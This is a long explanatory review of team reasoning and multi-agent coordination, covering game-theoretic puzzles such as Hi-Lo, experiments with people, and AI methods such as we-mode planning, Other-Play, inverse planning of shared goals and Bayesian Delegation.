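Bacharach also considered what a team reasoner should do when unsure whether the other person reasons the same way. Let ω (omega) be the probability that any given player does. In Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that team reasoners cooperate and everyone else defects. The pair's expected payoff is

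8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)².

The pair's expected payoff is above the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is more than 1/2. The pair can expect 6.96 at ω = 0.8 but only 5.84 at ω = 0.4, so even a committed team reasoner should defect at ω = 0.4.

With the payoffs used earlier, Bacharach's theory implies that a team reasoner should cooperate even with someone who is certain to defect, and so get 0, because one agent cooperating alone produces a higher average than mutual defection. Sugden rejects this. In his account, people reason as a team only when they have some assurance that the others will too, and only to reach outcomes that benefit every member. His later work also counts any mutually beneficial convention as a solution, even if a better one exists. Gold and Colman point out that the theory therefore no longer singles out High in Hi-Lo, since both players choosing Low also qualifies.

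### The objection that the argument assumes a group

Team reasoning derives each agent's action from the pair's goal, but it assumes, as its second premise, that both agents identify with the pair. A critic can fairly ask where that identification comes from.

Bacharach thought that whether someone identifies with a group is a matter of psychology. He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who notices that both players do better by cooperating may see a problem "for us", while someone who notices the chance of a double-cross may see a problem "for me". He thought that Hi-Lo normally prompts the first view and that the Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably. On this account people don't choose to identify with a group, so it makes no sense to ask whether doing so is rational. Sugden thinks people do choose, but that rationality doesn't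 require either choice.

The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rationality to determine which unit should act. She argued that an individual can see that a group could bring about outcomes the individual prefers to anything achievable alone. Gold and Colman doubt that this settles which unit should act, because it judges the group by the individual's goals. One could equally judge the individual by the group's goals, or by the individual's goals at a single moment, since a person's preferences can change from day to day. They conclude that the reasons for identifying with a group are more likely to be moral.

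Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, asks what entitles one team reasoner to believe that the other is one too. If the belief has to rest on evidence about how the other will behave, the players seem to be predicting each other again, which team reasoning was meant to avoid. Roth argues that if team reasoning is distinct from individual reasoning, the belief must be rational without resting on evidence.

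This objection refutes the claim that rationality alone leads two strangers to choose High. It matters much less to an engineer with two robots, who can make the second premise true by giving both the same program and telling each that they share it.

### Can team reasoning turn two people into one subject?

Two people who reason as a team have not necessarily become one agent. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) uses the term *aggregate subject* for an agent whose parts are themselves agents. A physical comparison is the Portuguese man o' war, an animal made up of smaller animals. It is distinct from them because they can be replaced while it lives on.

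Butterfill describes how team reasoning might produce such a subject. Two people each take themselves to be parts of a larger agent, and both attribute the same preferences to it. They rank the joint actions by those preferences, and each does their part of a top-ranked one. If the resulting behaviour is consistent enough, decision theory can model the pair as a single agent. The larger agent then really exists, on the view that having preferences just means behaving in a way that fits such a model. The account needs to deal with ties, because if two joint actions rank equally high and each person does part of a different one, the pair will not look much like one agent.

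The larger agent's preferences can differ from those of its members. In one of Sugden's examples, every member of a group prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs higher. Sugden calls this possibility *autonomy*.

*The Autonomy Dilemma (Objection to Pacherie)*, a set of teaching notes by Butterfill, presents a dilemma about autonomy as an objection to using team reasoning to explain shared intention. Suppose a stranger helps a parent lift a pushchair on to a bus. If team reasoning requires a new agent with its own autonomous preferences, it can't explain this case, because two strangers are unlikely to have settled what that agent prefers. If it doesn't require autonomy, they are just two self-interested people who are optimistic about each other, which isn't enough for a shared intention.

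Hi-Lo falls under the second half of the dilemma, because the pair wants exactly what each player wants. But standard game theory fails to justify each player's optimism about the other, so team reasoning explains something useful there even if it creates no new subject. Someone who only wants a joint plan carried out usually doesn't need to pursue the question further. Butterfill concludes that people can deliberately live by different theories of acting together. One couple may wash the dishes as parts of a larger agent, while another does so with two matching individual intentions, and no single theory need describe both.

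### Experiments with people

The main rival explanation of how people coordinate is *cognitive hierarchy theory*, which says that players reason about each other in levels. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks the most noticeable option. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In Hi-Lo, level 1 chooses High because it is the better response to a random partner, and level 2 chooses High because level 1 does. Team reasoning also predicts High, so we can't use Hi-Lo to test which theory is right.

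In a game with three options, two players each get 10 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 9 if both choose C, and nothing if they fail to match. They see the options in different random orders and without the letters, so they can't agree to take "the first 10".

| Rule that both players follow | Chance of matching | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Choose either 10 at random | 50% | 5 |
| Choose the 9 | 100% | 9 |

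Team reasoners who compare these rules should choose the 9. A level-1 player should choose a 10, because it yields 10/3 on average against a random partner, while the 9 yields only 3. Level-2 players expect a level-1 partner, so they also choose a 10 and get nothing half the time.

Labels can separate the theories in the same way. Two people might be asked to name the same city from a list of Paris, Rome, Venice and Hull. Few people would pick Hull if asked simply to choose a city, so a player who guesses what others are drawn to will avoid it. But Hull is the odd one out, so "choose the odd one out" is a good rule for a pair. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used this kind of difference to test the two theories in *Explaining Focal Points*. Some people picked an item, others guessed what the pickers had chosen, and others tried to match a partner. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right,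 people trying to match should build on what the pickers favour. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

Later experiments are also mixed, though team reasoning does fairly well:

- Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) used five games with three options per player. Each game had one equilibrium and a different outcome that was better for both players. In all five, most people chose their part of the better outcome. This counts against standard game theory but does not rule out every rival to team reasoning.
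- Butler (2012) tested 25 assorted games with two options per player, then 20 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken. People's choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but Bacharach's ω did not predict how often they would make the team choice.
- Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, compared team reasoning with giving the best response to a random partner. The results generally favoured team reasoning.

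Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, added a third theory, *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, in which a player chooses as though the other will foresee the choice and respond to it. They designed games in which the theories made different predictions. Each player had three or four options, and no outcome was best for both. Level-1 guessing predicted choices best, especially in the games with four options. Strong Stackelberg reasoning did well in the games with three options, and team reasoning did well in both.

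Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2017) tested six theories using the Centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to continue, which helps the pair, or to stop and take the larger share. They used four versions of the game and a fifth in which players chose their whole strategy at the start. Only team reasoning and fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people decide by the gist of a situation, explained the choices in all five.

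Someone planning for two people therefore can't assume that both will reason as a team. A plan is safer if a level-1 guesser and a team reasoner would both choose it, as they do in Hi-Lo. Otherwise, the planner should tell both people which plan to follow.

### We-mode planning

An engineer can program a robot to reason as part of a team. *Cooperative Human-Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* (Hakli) proposes a method called *we-mode planning*, a name that comes from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. In the we-mode, a group has its own attitudes and selects a joint action, and its members carry out their parts like the limbs of one body. *Planning in the we-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) connects this with planning theories in which a rational agent sticks to long-term goals and doesn't recalculate what is best at every step.

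Suppose a person and a robot are laying a table. The robot plans for both of them together, finds that the quickest plan is for one to carry plates and the other cutlery, and does its own part. It doesn't first have to predict what the person would do alone.

Hakli gives three conditions for the method, and the table shows why each is needed:

- *The person and the robot have the same goal.* If the person is in fact clearing the table, the robot will put back every plate that the person removes.
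- *They evaluate plans in the same way.* If the robot wants to finish quickly and the person wants to avoid breakages, they may choose different plans for the same goal.
- *They can see each other's actions.* Two plans may be equally quick, with the person and the robot swapping jobs. If both reach for the plates, the robot can see this and take the cutlery.

Hakli expects the method to make robots behave more like humans and, in some cases, to make joint work more efficient. The third condition accounts for much of the method's practical value, because it lets the pair recover after picking different plans. It does not help two agents who must each make one choice without seeing the other's.

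### The Imagined We

We-mode planning starts with a shared goal, but the *Imagined We* model deals with agents who have not yet settled on one. Each agent imagines that a single mind, "We", controls all of them as parts of its body. The agent watches how everyone moves and infers the goal of "We" using Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities from evidence. It then does its own part in pursuing that goal.

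"We" has no intention at the start, so the agents have to create one. Here is a simplified version with two hunters and two equally good prey, one on the left and one on the right:

1. Both hunters begin by giving each prey a 50% chance of being the one that "We" wants.
2. Each hunter privately draws a guess from those probabilities and moves towards that prey.
3. Each looks at both movements, including its own. Suppose they assume that each hunter moves towards the prey that "We" wants 80% of the time.
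4. If they have moved in opposite directions, the evidence cancels out and they try again. If both have moved left, the probability that "We" wants the left-hand prey becomes (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%.
5. At the next step, each draws the left-hand prey 94% of the time, so both do so about 89% of the time, and further steps usually strengthen the agreement.

The hunters first agree on which prey to chase by chance, and the agreement lasts because each treats it as evidence of a joint intention. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* shows that, in a real-time hunting task, agents using the model can converge this way from a random start and stay committed while other tempting prey are around.

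Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting*, had people play a real-time hunting game without communicating, so the players had to rely on what they could see. They kept cooperating well even with many possible targets, although each extra target gave them another way to end up chasing different ones.

*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compares people with two kinds of artificial hunter. One kind used the Imagined We model. The other learned by trial and error, with all the hunters receiving the same reward. People and Imagined We hunters maintained high team performance, while the trial-and-error hunters did not. This fits the lesson of Hi-Lo that giving agents the same payoff removes their reason to compete but does not determine which of several good goals they should pursue.

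The model relies on hunters being able to change course before they commit. Robert and Liz, lost in their department store, can't see each other, so neither can infer from the other's movements where "We" want to go.

### Conventions that only two copies understand

People who can't see each other often rely on a convention instead. If Robert and Liz met at the café the last time they were separated, they can go there again without reasoning as a team. But a convention isn't always good for the pair. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes a game in which two people contest a resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands all of it and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0, and if they fight, each loses 5. Once everyone expects the person in one position to demand and the person in the other to back down, neither gains by doing anything else. The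 pair then gets a total of 3, when sharing would have given them 4.

Artificial agents develop conventions when engineers train two copies of a program together, a method called *self-play*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with ten levers in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies that train together will eventually match on one of the nine by luck, learn to repeat it, and score 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different lever. If we put one agent from each pair together, the chance that they learned the same lever is only one in nine, so their average score is 0.11.

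Other-Play changes the training by randomly relabelling the nine equivalent levers for one of the two players in each round, so "pull the third lever" stops working as a convention. Any of the nine now gives an average of 0.11, but the odd lever always gives 0.9, so the agents learn to pull that one. Agents trained separately learn the same choice and score 0.9 when paired. Team reasoning also leads to choosing the 9 in the game with two 10s and a 9.

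Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. One standard kind of agent scored about 24 out of 25 with the partner it had trained with, but only about 2.5 with separately trained agents of the same kind. Other-Play, together with an extra training task, raised the score with separately trained partners to about 22. To use the method, someone has to specify which features of a game are interchangeable, which is easy for levers and for the colours of Hanabi cards but harder for most real tasks.

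Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem when agents worked with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people, because their play relied on a partner moving exactly as a copy would. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people, cooperated better with real people.

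### Recent results with unfamiliar partners

Overcooked became a standard test of whether an agent can work with a partner it has never met. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) argue that agents failed in the original game mostly because they met unfamiliar situations, not because they followed different conventions. During self-play, an agent sees only the situations that it and its copy create. If a new partner leaves an onion on an unusual counter, the agent may not know what to do. Separately trained agents worked together successfully once their training included situations that unfamiliar partners might create. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of the game in which players have private information and need to agree on how to communicate it.

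Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead of the partners. They trained agents by self-play in kitchens from a program that can generate billions of them. A habit such as "always go round the left side" fails in a kitchen with no route on the left, so the agents had to learn more general habits for staying out of each other's way. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods.

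Language models have learned from human writing which answers people find obvious, which helps them choose the same answer as a partner. Two copies of one model will also match every time if they see the same prompt and always give their most probable answer. This is not evidence that they reasoned as a team, and the match can disappear if one copy sees the options in a different order or if the partner is a different model.

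In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied language models in a pure coordination game. They repeatedly paired up agents from groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single name.

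Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them at the start. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed which name the group was likely to adopt. A small minority that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention, once it was large enough. The experiment shows that language models can build a convention together over many rounds, which is easier than matching a stranger on the first attempt.

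## Predicting two agents from a goal they share

Someone who only watches two agents can also treat them as one. A guard who sees two people carrying a ladder towards a house may want to know whether they are going to clean the windows or break in. The guard starts with their actions and looks for the shared goal that best explains them, which is the reverse of planning.

### Working backwards from actions

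Psychologists and AI researchers call this *inverse planning*. The observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals without too much effort. The observer works out what someone with each possible goal would probably do, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best fit what happened. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces the mathematical version to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009.

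Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, describe a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. We can infer that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the third truck was there. Even with one person, the observer has to infer both a goal and a belief. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out a rule for inferring a separate goal and a separate set of beliefs for each agent.

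The computation needed to predict two agents separately grows quickly when they think about each other. Suppose there are four possible goals, and each agent has a goal and a guess about the other's goal. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 possibilities for each agent and 256 for the pair, even without guesses about each other's guesses. If we treat the pair as a single agent with one goal, there are only four possibilities.

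### One mind for the whole team

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the problem by treating two agents as one system with a shared goal. In the paper's maze game, a human and a robot work together to fetch one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The two can pass keys to each other, but only the human can pick up a gem. The human may give the robot an instruction at the start. An outside observer tries to work out which gem they want.

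The observer treats the team as a *group agent*, one mind with one goal and one plan. The model has four parts:

1. *Goal prior.* Each gem starts with a probability of 25%.
2. *Joint plan.* For each gem, the model computes the cheapest way for the two to fetch it together. It allows for mistakes by giving worse actions a lower probability. At the setting that Ying and colleagues chose, an action that adds one step's cost to the plan is about 37% as likely as the best action.
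3. *Instruction.* The model picks out what the robot has to do in the best plan, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then supplies the probability that someone requesting those actions would use the words that the human used.
4. *Actions.* The joint plan gives a probability for each move by each agent.

The observer gives every goal a weight and updates it after each pair of actions:

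starting weight = prior × probability of the instruction under that goal's plan

new weight = old weight × probability of the human's action × probability of the robot's action

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

Suppose there are two possible goals with equal priors and no instruction. The human's action has a probability of 0.8 under goal 1 and 0.3 under goal 2, and the robot's has a probability of 0.9 under goal 1 and 0.5 under goal 2. The probability of goal 1 becomes

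(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.36 / 0.435 = 0.83.

A second pair of actions with the same probabilities would raise the probability of goal 1 to 0.96. An instruction given before either agent acts can have nearly the same effect. If the human had begun with a request three times as likely under goal 1, the first pair of actions would have raised the probability to 0.94.

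The human's silence is also evidence about the shared goal. Ying and colleagues assume that the human speaks 95% of the time when the robot has something important to do, and 5% of the time otherwise. In a maze where the human needs help to reach three of the four gems, silence would raise the probability that the fourth is the goal from 25% to 86%.

### How well it matches people

Ying and colleagues compared the model with 120 people, using 20 animated scenes set in six mazes. Only half of the participants saw the human's instructions. Each scene paused four or five times, and participants marked every gem they thought the team might be after.

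In one scene, the human could walk straight to the green gem, but the robot and the other three gems were behind a red door and a blue door. The human asked the robot to unlock the blue door. The participants and the model immediately favoured the yellow and blue gems, which were nearer that door. Participants who hadn't seen the request took much longer to rule out green.

The table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem:

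| Observer | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| Model, with instructions | 64% | 65% | 99% |
| People, without instructions | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| Model, without instructions | 25% | 55% | 98% |

The model's judgements correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the model did not use the instructions, its correlation with the judgements of people who had seen them fell to 0.87.

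These results are impressive, but every team in the experiment was cooperating, and participants had to say what "the team" wanted. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can detect that two agents have no shared goal. The model can't do this, because its probabilities for the possible shared goals must add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible goals, both equally likely at first, and two rivals make a pair of moves that has a probability of 0.01 under goal 1 and 0.001 under goal 2. Neither goal explains the moves well, but the model still gives goal 1 a probability of 91%.

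We can fix this by adding the possibility that the agents are acting separately. If we give this possibility a prior of 10%, split the rest equally between the two goals, and assume that separate agents would make those moves with probability 0.2, its probability rises to 80%. The hard part is working out what separate agents would do.

The model also assumes that people act efficiently. Ying and colleagues noticed that its inferences could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra turns.

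### Why would one mind give itself instructions?

Ying and colleagues admit that the model has a "peculiar aspect". If the human and the robot share one mind, both already know the plan, so the human has no reason to tell the robot anything.

They offer two defences of the model. The first is that it is an approximation that takes little computation and lets an observer infer the goal without tracking what each agent knows. The second is that it resembles the Imagined We model, so a robot that doesn't know the goal can use the same calculation to find it.

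The approximation distorts the evidence by treating the robot as if it knew the goal. Suppose the human wants the blue gem, but the robot misunderstands and heads for the yellow one. The robot's moves show only what the robot believes, but the observer counts them as evidence that the team wants the yellow gem. This matters little unless the instructions are vague.

The problem is worse if the robot itself uses the model. Suppose it considers two goals equally likely, guesses goal 2 at random, and makes a move that is four times as likely under goal 2. If it then counts that move as evidence, it becomes 80% confident in its random guess. Ying and colleagues therefore say that the robot should exclude its own actions from the evidence. The hunters in the Imagined We model could count their own movements because it didn't matter which prey they chose, as long as they all chose the same one.

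### Inferring a relationship as well as a goal

Chen and colleagues recently used a single joint agent to explain a different kind of inference. When we see two people eating from the same burrito, we tend to conclude that they are close friends or a couple. In the model, the pair chooses actions by weighing how much it wants something against two costs:

cost = physical effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

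Risk measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ controls how fast discomfort falls as intimacy grows.

Suppose that biting the same burrito has a risk of 5, fetching a knife to cut it takes an effort of 2, and γ is 1. Two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2 would feel a discomfort of 4, so they should fetch the knife. A couple with an intimacy of 0.9 would feel a discomfort of only 0.5, so they should bite. Seeing two people share bites is therefore evidence that they are close. But if the nearest knife is farther away and fetching it takes an effort of 6, both pairs should bite, so sharing bites is much weaker evidence of closeness.

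In six experiments, 1,554 people read short stories about everyday situations. Before and after learning what a pair did, some people judged how much the pair wanted something, and others judged how close the two were. As the model predicts, sharing bites was weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair was very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's changes of mind was about 0.99, but this was calculated from averages across many stories, which remove much of the variation between them. A version without the discomfort term could not explain why the relationship mattered.

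The model also predicted people's judgements about sharing a bed, lending an unlocked phone and disclosing a salary. Its settings were estimated only from the food stories, and its predictions correlated with those judgements at 0.977.

Chen and colleagues think modelling one joint mind is enough here because the questions are about the pair. They add that an observer may need to model separate minds when the two people's expectations differ, for example when one takes part reluctantly or without consenting. A single mind cannot be reluctant about something it has chosen, so an observer using the joint model would interpret pressure as a sign that the two people are close.

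### Are the agents cooperating or competing?

An observer who isn't sure that two agents are cooperating needs a model of what they would do if they weren't. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, built one for players who each have to judge whether the other is cooperating. Two players move around a grid, and each loses 1 point for every move they attempt. A player who reaches a goal of their own colour gets 10 points and ends the round, so both players can score only if they arrive on the same turn.

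Each player can plan in a cooperative or a competitive mode. In the cooperative mode, a player imagines a group agent that controls both players and maximises a weighted average of their payoffs, then carries out its own part of the group agent's plan. In the competitive mode, a player pursues its own payoff and expects the other player to head straight for that other player's goal. After each round, a player uses Bayes' rule to judge which mode the other was using.

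Both players reaching their goals is stronger evidence of cooperation in some games than in others. Suppose a player starts out thinking the other is equally likely to be cooperating or competing, and then both reach their goals. If this happens 70% of the time when the other is cooperating and 50% of the time when the other is competing, the probability of cooperation rises only to 58%. If it happens just 5% of the time when the other is competing, the probability rises to 93%.

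The players can also infer the weights. In one game, the player who takes a detour earns 7 and the player who waits earns 9. The total is 16 either way, so equal weights don't determine who should take the detour. If player 1 takes it once, both players infer that the pair gives player 1 less weight, and player 1 becomes more likely to take it again. A player who stubbornly refuses the detour can therefore gain a lasting advantage.

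Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on about 50 pairs of people in each of four games. Each pair played 30 rounds, and the model used the earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. They also tested versions that always cooperated or always competed. The table gives the correlation between how often each pair reached their goals together and how often the model predicted it:

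| Game | Both modes | Always cooperates | Always competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Social dilemma 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

The version that always cooperates uses only the group agent. It predicts reasonably well when the players mainly need to coordinate, but it is almost useless in the second social dilemma, where each player is tempted to take the points alone. The gem experiment had no such test. The full model's success is less surprising than it looks, because its predictions used each pair's behaviour in earlier rounds. Predicting that each pair would repeat its last result might also have done well, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model only with the two simpler versions.

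### Finding alliances in a larger group

With three agents, the observer has to work out who is cooperating with whom. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) had outside observers infer this from a stag hunt on a grid. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, but at least two hunters had to reach it together, and those who caught it shared the points.

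The model builds each possible explanation from two kinds of planning. Agents on the same team plan as one agent, while an agent outside the team plans its best response to what it expects the team to do. The model can therefore represent two hunters who cooperate to compete with a third. The observer then finds which arrangement of teams best explains the hunters' movements.

Shum and colleagues showed 37 people nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. At three points in each scene, participants rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model closely matched their 81 average ratings, and both the participants and the model often reached a conclusion after a single move. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned back for a hare. This single reversal changed both the participants' ratings and the model's.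 In another scene, people recognised a team sooner than the model, perhaps because they expect more cooperation than the model's equal priors imply.

Participants also predicted each hunter's next move, and the model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7. A model in which hunters reasoned about each other but never planned as a team did significantly worse, so including joint planning improved the fit.

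In every scene, though, hunters on a team had to converge on the same square. An observer who only noted which hunters were approaching the same stag might have given similar answers. Shum and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the model in settings where teammates help by opening doors or blocking rivals.

The calculation also scales poorly. There are five ways to divide three agents into teams (counting a lone agent as a team), 52 ways to divide five, and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

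### Sharing some sub-tasks but not others

Two agents can also act as one system for part of a job and separately for the rest. Two cooks might chop different vegetables on their own, then work together to get a plate across a counter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for such cases, *Bayesian Delegation*, in *Too many cooks*. Each cook keeps a probability for every way of assigning cooks to sub-tasks, including those that put both cooks on the same sub-task.

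Suppose that the sub-tasks are chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, and that the four possible assignments start out equally likely. Cook A steps towards the tomato and cook B towards the lettuce. If a cook steps towards its assigned vegetable 80% of the time, the probabilities become:

| Cook A's sub-task | Cook B's sub-task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lettuce | 64% |
| Tomato | Tomato | 16% |
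| Lettuce | Lettuce | 16% |
| Lettuce | Tomato | 4% |

Each cook then acts on the most probable assignment. If that puts them on different sub-tasks, each predicts where the other will go and plans around it. If it puts them on the same sub-task, each plans as if a central planner controlled both cooks, then carries out its own half of the plan. An onlooker can make the same inferences, because the method relies only on what everyone can see.

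Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. Here each method is paired with copies of itself:

| Method | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 |
| Never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 |
| Starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 |
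| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 |

Most of the benefit for two cooks came from being able to share a sub-task. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, and those who could not plan jointly never learned to pass things across it. Starting with guesses that favour sub-tasks the cooks can finish quickly also helped a lot. Updating those guesses by watching the others saved only about two steps with two cooks but about seven with three.

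In a separate test, 45 people watched six scenes and judged who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than any of the alternatives. Its main weakness is that a cook can't detect when its own part of a shared sub-task is over. After passing a lettuce across the counter for the other cook to chop, it should move on, but it still treats the chopping as a job for both.

### When it pays to model two minds

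Treating two agents as one mind does not guarantee correct predictions, even when they share a goal. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play a 15-round game. Every round, each agent chose A or B. Both scored 5 if their choices differed and 0 if they matched, so a perfect score was 75.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent expects its partner to repeat A, so it switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two level-1 agents will therefore stay with A forever, while two level-0 agents, or a level-0 and a level-2 agent, will keep switching together. When the agents could remember only the previous round, these three pairings scored 0, and every pair one level apart scored 75.

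A group agent would choose A with one body and B with the other, so an observer who treats each pair as a group agent would predict a score of 75 for every pair. To predict the failures, the observer has to know how deeply each agent reasons. Reasoning more deeply didn't help in itself, since two level-2 agents also scored 0.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves. It scored at least 70 with every fixed partner. Two copies of one version scored 0 together because they kept adapting in the same way, but copies of a version that randomised more averaged 64 to 68. The levels mattered less when the agents had three options and behaved more erratically. In that setting, mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66, because even a wrong prediction about the partner often led to a different choice.

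Modelling the agents as separate minds also helps when one knows something that the other does not. Suppose a human and a robot both want the blue gem, but someone has moved the blue key without the robot noticing. The robot walks to where the key used to be, which is also on the way to the red gem. This move has a probability of 0.6 under the red goal, and 0.1 under the blue goal if the robot knows the key has moved. Starting from equal priors, an observer who assumes that the team shares all its knowledge becomes 86% confident in red. Another observer allows a 50% chance that the robot doesn't know, in which case it would make the move 70% of the time under the blue goal. The overall probability of the move under the blue goal is then 0.4, and this observer's confidence in red rises only to 60%.

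Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that store their own beliefs about the world separately from what they think another agent believes. In one test, two agents in opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid had to swap places. Agents that couldn't model each other both took the short route, collided in the middle and got stuck. When one agent could model the other, it predicted the collision and went round. In a second test, agents without this ability raced for the only apple they knew about, while an agent that could model its rival looked elsewhere and found another.

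These tests compare agents that model each other with agents that don't, so they don't show that two such agents do better than one joint planner. A joint planner would also have avoided the collision. Pitliya and colleagues' stronger argument is that agents often have different knowledge and goals, which a shared model cannot represent.

This approach takes more computation. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) work out how much more in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*. A level-3 agent that assumes its partner is exactly one level below it has to solve roughly three planning problems once. If it is unsure of the partner's level and revises its estimate 20 times, it has to solve roughly three problems each time, or roughly 60 in all. No algorithm can exactly solve every case in which the agent is unsure, so Zhu and colleagues use an approximation, which they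 haven't yet tested in experiments.

Modelling many levels of reasoning is rarely worthwhile when the agents are people. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that people may reach the third or fourth level in easy number games but sometimes struggle with the second when the payoffs are complicated. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) finds higher levels especially useful in negotiations where the other side is unpredictable or has private information. In those negotiations the agents' conflict drives their behaviour, so a model restricted to their shared goals would predict it badly however many levels it included.

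An observer that tries to model two agents separately can also end up treating them as one. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), AI models read a transcript and inferred what one of the participants cared about most. With the same transcript, they were right 66.6% of the time when their own payoffs matched that participant's and 51.6% of the time when their payoffs were reversed. The models were partly projecting their own goals onto the participant. Before relying on an AI observer to detect a conflict between two agents, we should therefore change the observer's payoffs and see whether its answer changes.

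## Testing whether the pair behaves like a single agent

A one-agent model can fit everything two agents have done and still be useless. Suppose the model gives the pair a payoff of 7 for every joint action. Every joint action is then equally good, so the model fits whatever the pair does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that such a model makes no false predictions, but only because it rules nothing out. Inverse planning has a milder form of this weakness, since some goal on the observer's list always comes out as the most probable.

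Jørgensen and colleagues call something a *non-trivial agent* only if it changes its rule of behaviour when its circumstances change. A thermostat that always switches the heating on below 18 degrees, whatever gas costs, doesn't qualify, but flatmates who reset it when the price doubles do. They also prove that parts which never change their rules cannot together form a non-trivial agent, provided that the one-agent model distinguishes all the situations that the parts can distinguish.

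### Changing the incentives

To check a one-agent model properly, we have to change something and see whether the model still gives the right answer. The test has four steps:

1. Build a detailed model in which the two agents decide separately.
2. Build a simple model in which one agent with one objective chooses the joint action.
3. Write a translation between them. It says which pair of separate actions counts as which joint action, and what a change in the separate agents' incentives amounts to in the simple model.
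4. Change the incentives in the detailed model, let the agents settle into an equilibrium, and translate the result. Then translate the change itself and let the single agent respond to it. The two answers must match for every change that the translation covers, and also when nothing changes.

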